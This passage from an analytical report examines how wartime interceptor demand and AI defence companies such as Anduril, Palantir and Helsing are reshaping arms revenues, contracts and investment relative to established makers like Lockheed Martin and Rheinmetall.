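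Cheap drones explain only part of this demand. THAAD and the SM-3 are designed to stop ballistic missiles and have no practical use against a low-flying Shahed. The United States also fired many offensive missiles at Iran that it has to replace. The Pentagon had wanted more interceptors before the war began, and in January 2026 Lockheed Martin announced an agreement to raise PAC-3 MSE production from about 600 to 2,000 a year. The fighting made the need more pressing, but some of the increase would probably have happened anyway.

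Buying 2,000 PAC-3 MSE interceptors a year at $4 million each would cost $8 billion, more than the Senate bill provides for all drones and counter-drone systems. Foreign customers would pay for some of them. But money is hard to move once a government signs a multiyear contract, and the Senate committee warns that too many such contracts would limit the Pentagon's ability to adapt. If the Pentagon decided in 2028 that it wanted far more drones, it could find much of its munitions budget already promised to interceptors.

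Both parties in Congress seem willing to pay for new missiles, though they disagree about the war that used up the old ones. The Patriot, THAAD and Standard missiles are all American designs, and most countries can't build anything comparable. So although Iran's cheap drones helped to empty the stocks, much of the money to refill them will go to the United States, which already produces and exports the most arms.

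## Are AI companies displacing the established arms makers?

AI companies are growing much faster than the established arms makers but have so far taken very little of the market. SIPRI's ranking of the 100 largest arms companies for 2025 includes two American AI specialists for the first time. Anduril Industries, founded in 2017, makes drones, missiles, sensor towers and the software that connects them. Palantir Technologies sells software that helps armed forces analyse data and identify targets. SIPRI cites the Maven Smart System, a Pentagon project involving Palantir, as an example of the growing military use of AI. American forces used it to identify targets in Iran from February 2026.

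### Fast growth from a small base

The ranks, revenues and growth rates below come from Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues. The last column is calculated from them.

| Company | Rank, 2025 | Arms revenue | Real growth | Revenue added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | 1 | $68.3 billion | 2.8% | $1.9 billion |
| General Dynamics | 6 | $36.6 billion | 5.8% | $2.0 billion |
| Boeing | 7 | $34.2 billion | 8.9% | $2.8 billion |
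| Anduril | 80 | $2.0 billion | 115% | $1.1 billion |
| Palantir | 93 | $1.4 billion | 67% | $0.6 billion |

Boeing added more arms revenue than Anduril and Palantir combined. The two newcomers accounted for about 3 per cent of the Top 100's growth, while the ten largest companies still earned $358 billion, or 47 per cent of the Top 100's arms revenue. Al-Monitor's *US AI giants join top arms makers amid record sales* (2026) gives a slightly lower figure for Anduril, $1.89 billion, but the comparison still holds.

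When these companies entered the rankings also depends on the list. Defense News (2025) already ranked Palantir 70th and Anduril 93rd for 2024. It put Palantir's defence revenue that year at nearly $1.6 billion, more than SIPRI gives for 2025, so the two lists must count Palantir's military work differently. Fast growth doesn't guarantee a higher rank. Kratos, an American drone maker, raised its defence revenue by 38 per cent in 2024 but slipped from 89th to 91st on the Defense News list.

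The order near the top of SIPRI's ranking changed in 2025, but not because of the AI newcomers. Northrop Grumman fell from third in 2024 (SIPRI 2025) to fifth as two companies based outside the United States overtook it.

A small share now could still become a large one, because growth compounds. If two companies keep growing at constant rates, the smaller one catches up after t years:

t = ln(R ÷ r) ÷ ln[(1 + g) ÷ (1 + G)]

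R and G are the larger company's revenue and growth rate, and r and g are the smaller company's. If Lockheed Martin keeps growing at 2.8 per cent a year, the formula gives:

| Anduril's growth per year | Years to match Lockheed Martin |
|---|---|
| 115% | 4.8 |
| 50% | 9.3 |
| 25% | 18 |

The first row extrapolates from one exceptional year, and companies usually grow more slowly as they get bigger. To match Lockheed in under five years, Anduril would need arms revenue of nearly $80 billion a year, more than a fifth of what all 38 American companies in the Top 100 combined earned from arms in 2025.

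Investors are nevertheless betting on very large growth. An employee share sale in October 2026 valued Anduril at about $90 billion (Dina, 2026, *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May*). Lockheed was worth $130 billion in July (Jeans and Wang, 2026, *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation*). Anduril's valuation is about 41 times its total 2025 revenue of $2.2 billion, while Lockheed's is about 1.9 times its arms revenue. At Lockheed's ratio, Anduril would need about $47 billion in annual revenue to be worth $90 billion. It could justify the price with less revenue if its profit margins were higher than Lockheed's, but investors are clearly paying for sales that Anduril hasn't made yet.

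### Why software might favour a few suppliers

Developing a program that recognises tanks costs about the same however many drones carry it. An extra copy costs almost nothing (v in the unit-cost formula is close to zero), so the cost per copy keeps falling as sales rise. A fighter's unit cost cannot fall below the cost of building one more aircraft.

This could make cheap drones much harder to produce. The drone in the earlier example costs $5 million to design and $20,000 to build. Suppose it also needs targeting software, which the maker can write from scratch for $100 million or adapt from an existing model for $2 million. Both software costs are made up.

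| Software | Cost each at 1,000 drones | Cost each at 100,000 drones | Small producer's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $25,000 | $20,050 | 25% |
| Written from scratch | $125,000 | $21,050 | 494% |
| Adapted from an existing model | $27,000 | $20,070 | 35% |

If both producers write their own software, the small one pays almost six times as much per drone, compared with less than three times as much in the fighter example. A small producer can avoid this cost by licensing another company's software, but it then relies on that company for updates and on that company's government for permission to export.

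Combat data could widen the gap. A company with thousands of systems in service can record real targets, jamming and mistakes, use the recordings to improve its software, and then sell more systems. For example, an Anduril executive said the company would use lessons from its systems around the world to keep improving Lattice, its command software, according to DefenseScoop's *Army awards Anduril $20B contract with an eye toward counter-drone capabilities* (2026).

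The need for **computing power** favours the countries that lead in civilian AI. Training a large model takes data centres that few companies can afford, and the biggest developers are American and Chinese. A defence start-up can rent computing power, but a government that wants to train secret military models at home needs enough of it there.

**Switching costs** protect a supplier once its software is in use. In March 2026, the Pentagon's counter-drone task force chose Anduril's Lattice as its common command system. Lattice uses data from radars, cameras and acoustic sensors to track drones, and passes targets to weapons. Anduril's products already exchange data with hundreds of military systems (U.S. Army, 2026). A rival would have to rebuild and test many of those connections, and crews would have to learn a new system, so a somewhat lower price might not win the business.

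These advantages suggest that the arms industry will become more concentrated in the United States and China, even if dozens of countries build drones. Other countries would make the airframes, while a few American and Chinese companies would supply the software and keep most of the profit. This reasoning extends Caverley's argument that complexity and economies of scale push arms production towards monopoly.

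There is modest evidence for the American half of the forecast, since both AI specialists in the Top 100 are American. The Chinese half is plausible given China's civilian AI industry, but it is harder to test because China publishes so little about who supplies AI to its armed forces.

### Could other states write their own software?

Smaller producers may not have to write everything from scratch. The developer of an **open-weight model** publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download the model and adapt it. In the table above, adapting an existing model cuts the small producer's penalty from 494 to 35 per cent. The small producer still needs military data and good engineers, and it cannot control whether the developer publishes the next version. Armed forces may also distrust a model from a rival country because it could contain flaws that are hard to find.

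The software on a drone can also be fairly small. A drone under heavy jamming can't connect to a distant data centre, so its targeting software has to run on a cheap computer on board. A model that finds vehicles in video is far smaller than the models behind chatbots and takes far less computing power to train. Russia and Ukraine already use such software in combat. A lack of giant data centres is therefore unlikely to stop a middle-sized state from making it. That lack might matter more for systems like Maven, which combine information from many sources and don't have to fit inside a drone.

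Russia and Ukraine have more recent experience of drone warfare than any other country, so the United States and China do not have the best combat data in every field. Foreign companies can gain some of this experience by supplying Russia or Ukraine. Helsing, a German AI company, was delivering several hundred of its HX-2 attack drones a month to Ukraine in January 2026, according to Sacra, an investment research site. Old combat data also loses some of its value when the enemy changes its jamming or camouflage, so a data advantage is harder to keep.

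**Open technical standards** would make it easier to switch suppliers. If all drones, sensors and command systems exchanged data in the same published format, a buyer could replace one without replacing the others. The Pentagon's contract announcement describes Anduril's Lattice software as both "proprietary" and "open-architecture". Other companies can connect their products to Lattice, but Anduril owns it. A buyer can therefore replace a connected radar easily, but the open architecture is much less help in replacing Lattice itself.

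The best evidence against the forecast comes from governments that insist on national suppliers, even if they have to pay more. In Großwald's *Helsing and Eurenco Develop a Sovereign Modular Explosive Warhead*, Helsing's chief commercial officer argues that armed forces can't depend on weapons whose supply chains they don't control. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he is selling a European product, but the rules for the EU's SAFE loans are based on the same idea.

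Some governments are willing to depend on foreign companies for autonomous systems. In 2025 the Australian navy gave Anduril a five-year, $1.1 billion contract to develop autonomous undersea vehicles. Australia already buys most of its major arms from the United States, so relying on an American company for these vehicles changes little. A poor country with no AI industry may have no practical alternative to a foreign supplier.

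A few companies seem more likely to dominate the market for large command systems than the market for software on cheap drones. Command systems have more users, more connections and higher switching costs. Drone software is smaller, and many teams can already write it.

### What Anduril's $20 billion contract is worth

The US Army signed a contract with Anduril in March 2026 that news reports valued at $20 billion. The Army calls that figure the "maximum potential value, not an obligated amount". The contract runs for five years, and the Army can extend it for five more. It replaces more than 120 separate purchasing arrangements with a single set of prices and terms, so some of the $20 billion may be for products the military was already buying.

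The first order, for Lattice's role in counter-drone defence, was for $87 million, or about 0.4 per cent of the ceiling. If the military spent the full amount over ten years, Anduril would receive an average of $2 billion a year. That is about as much as its arms revenue in 2025, but only 3 per cent of Lockheed Martin's.

The U.S. Army made a similar agreement with Palantir in 2025. The agreement consolidated about 75 contracts and set a spending ceiling of $10 billion over up to ten years, again without committing the Army to spend that much.

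These contracts may matter more for how newcomers sell. Anduril's president, Matthew Steckman, called the new contract "an ordering guide" from which any federal agency can buy. Anduril offers products it already makes at prices agreed in advance, with discounts that grow as the government spends more in a year. The Army says the contract won't replace competition for future programmes. But an officer who needs something quickly may well order it from Anduril instead of waiting months for a new competition, and the discounts are another reason to do so.

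Anduril also takes on more risk. *A turning point at the Pentagon* (Mathews, 2026) explains that every order under the contract has a fixed price, so Anduril keeps any savings and pays for any overrun. Boeing agreed to similar terms for its KC-46 tanker aircraft and lost more than $7 billion on a contract worth less than $5 billion. A loss that size would be more than three times Anduril's 2025 revenue and could also harm the Army units that relied on its products.

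Anduril doesn't depend on the Army alone. On 6 October it announced a Navy shipyard contract worth up to $2.9 billion, more than its total revenue in 2025. As with the Army contract, it may receive less than the maximum.

### How German start-ups beat Rheinmetall, briefly

Germany's first large order for strike drones went to two start-ups, Helsing and Stark Defence. DroneXL (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the German armed forces had tested their weapons in December 2025 and that Rheinmetall, Germany's best-known arms maker, had failed to produce a working demonstrator. Arab News' *Germany to order strike drones worth $638 million* (2026) reports that the government then proposed a framework worth €4.3 billion.

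Parliament's budget committee approved the first orders on 25 February 2026 but was wary of promising two young companies as much as planned. The original ceilings were €1.46 billion for Helsing and €2.86 billion for Stark. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* reports that the committee limited each company to €1 billion and required the government to seek approval before spending more.

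Rheinmetall caught up quickly. On 22 April it signed its own framework contract for a loitering munition, the FV-014 (Fiorenza 2026, *Bundeswehr orders FV-014 loitering munition from Rheinmetall*).

| Company | Weapon | First order | Number ordered | Planned start of deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helsing | HX-2 | About €270 million | 4,300 | Early 2027 |
| Stark Defence | Virtus | About €270 million | 2,200 | 2026 or early 2027 |
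| Rheinmetall | FV-014 | €300 million | Not published | First half of 2027 |

In its announcement, Stark (2026) promises delivery in 2026, while Großwald gives early 2027. The orders work out at about €63,000 per HX-2 and €123,000 per Virtus, though they may also cover launchers, training or spare parts.

The start-ups won because they had working weapons when the armed forces wanted to test them. But the test delayed Rheinmetall by only about two months, and its first order was slightly larger than either of theirs. Rheinmetall says its framework agreement is worth billions of euros and includes an option for tens of thousands of drones. All three weapons still had to pass qualification, so any of the companies could still fall behind. So far, the German government has added the start-ups as suppliers and kept Rheinmetall.

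### How established makers respond

SIPRI found that arms companies have developed AI themselves, formed partnerships with AI companies or invested in them. Rheinmetall's FV-014 is an example of in-house development. According to Defense News headlines, Lockheed Martin announced a cheaper Patriot interceptor in July 2026, as well as a drone designed to disable 50 enemy drones in one flight. SIPRI reports that RTX of the United States and BAE Systems of the United Kingdom took steps in 2025 to put more AI into their products and services. It is hard to tell how much they earn from this AI because they can sell it as part of an aircraft, missile or radar.

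**Partnering** lets an established maker add AI without developing all of it. In November 2025 the German branch of the Swedish arms company Saab signed a three-year contract, worth at least €100 million, to put Helsing's Cirra software into the electronic warfare equipment that Saab makes for the Eurofighter. The deal puts Helsing's product on a fighter that Helsing could not have built itself. Deals like this raise an AI company's revenue without displacing the established maker.

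AI companies have also bought manufacturers. Helsing acquired Grob, a Bavarian aircraft maker, and is using it to build an uncrewed combat aircraft called the CA-1 Europa. Großwald (2026) reports that Helsing aims for a first flight in early 2027 and service from around 2029. Helsing still needed an aircraft factory despite its software, and Anduril has similarly taken on shipyard work. If these newcomers succeed, they may come to resemble the prime contractors they compete against, with large factories, long programmes and hardware production costs.

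Established companies have also had little reason to compete for AI contracts, because demand for their older products is strong. Rheinmetall's arms revenue rose by 28 per cent in 2025. All of its revenue that year came from arms, because it had sold its civilian businesses or converted them to military work. Lockheed benefited from American and European demand for missiles and interceptors. With 85 of the Top 100 companies growing, a newcomer can expand without taking customers from established ones. If military budgets stopped growing, it would be much clearer whether AI companies can win money that used to go to fighter aircraft and tanks.

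### Where the companies and their investors are based

Anduril, which is based in California, raised $5 billion in May 2026 in a round led by two American investment firms, Thrive Capital and Andreessen Horowitz. That was about a third of the $14.6 billion that defence technology companies raised in the first five months of the year, according to Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026). The previous record was $9.6 billion, for the whole of 2025.

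European start-ups have raised less, but still a lot. In July 2026 the German companies Helsing and Quantum Systems, a drone maker, raised $1.8 billion and $1.2 billion respectively, according to Reuters' *Europe's Helsing raises $1.8 billion, valuing defence group at $18 billion*. Helsing had sought $1.2 billion but raised more because so many investors wanted shares.

Much of Helsing's new money came from the United States. Latham (2026), the law firm that advised the lead investor, lists Dragoneer, Lightspeed, Goldman Sachs and JPMorganChase among the participants, along with Canada's public pension investor. American investors are therefore helping to finance a German competitor to American arms companies, and will share any profit. But Helsing's sales would still count as German in SIPRI's ranking, and the company would still need German permission to export from Germany.

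The rise of AI companies has so far changed the order of companies slightly and the order of states hardly at all. To return the American share of the Top 100's revenue to its 2020 level of 51 per cent, American AI companies would need about $79 billion of additional arms revenue, on top of what every company in the ranking already earns:

($352 billion + $79 billion) ÷ ($766 billion + $79 billion) ≈ 51%

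This is about 23 times what Anduril and Palantir earned together in 2025.

Helsing can't yet do much for Germany's position either. It can sell the German armed forces at most €1 billion (about $1.2 billion) worth of HX-2s. Even if Germany spent all of that in one year, it would be less than Palantir's 2025 arms revenue, which was only enough for 93rd place.

Türkiye's Baykar is probably still the drone company that has done most to raise its country's standing, and it had more arms revenue than Anduril in 2025.
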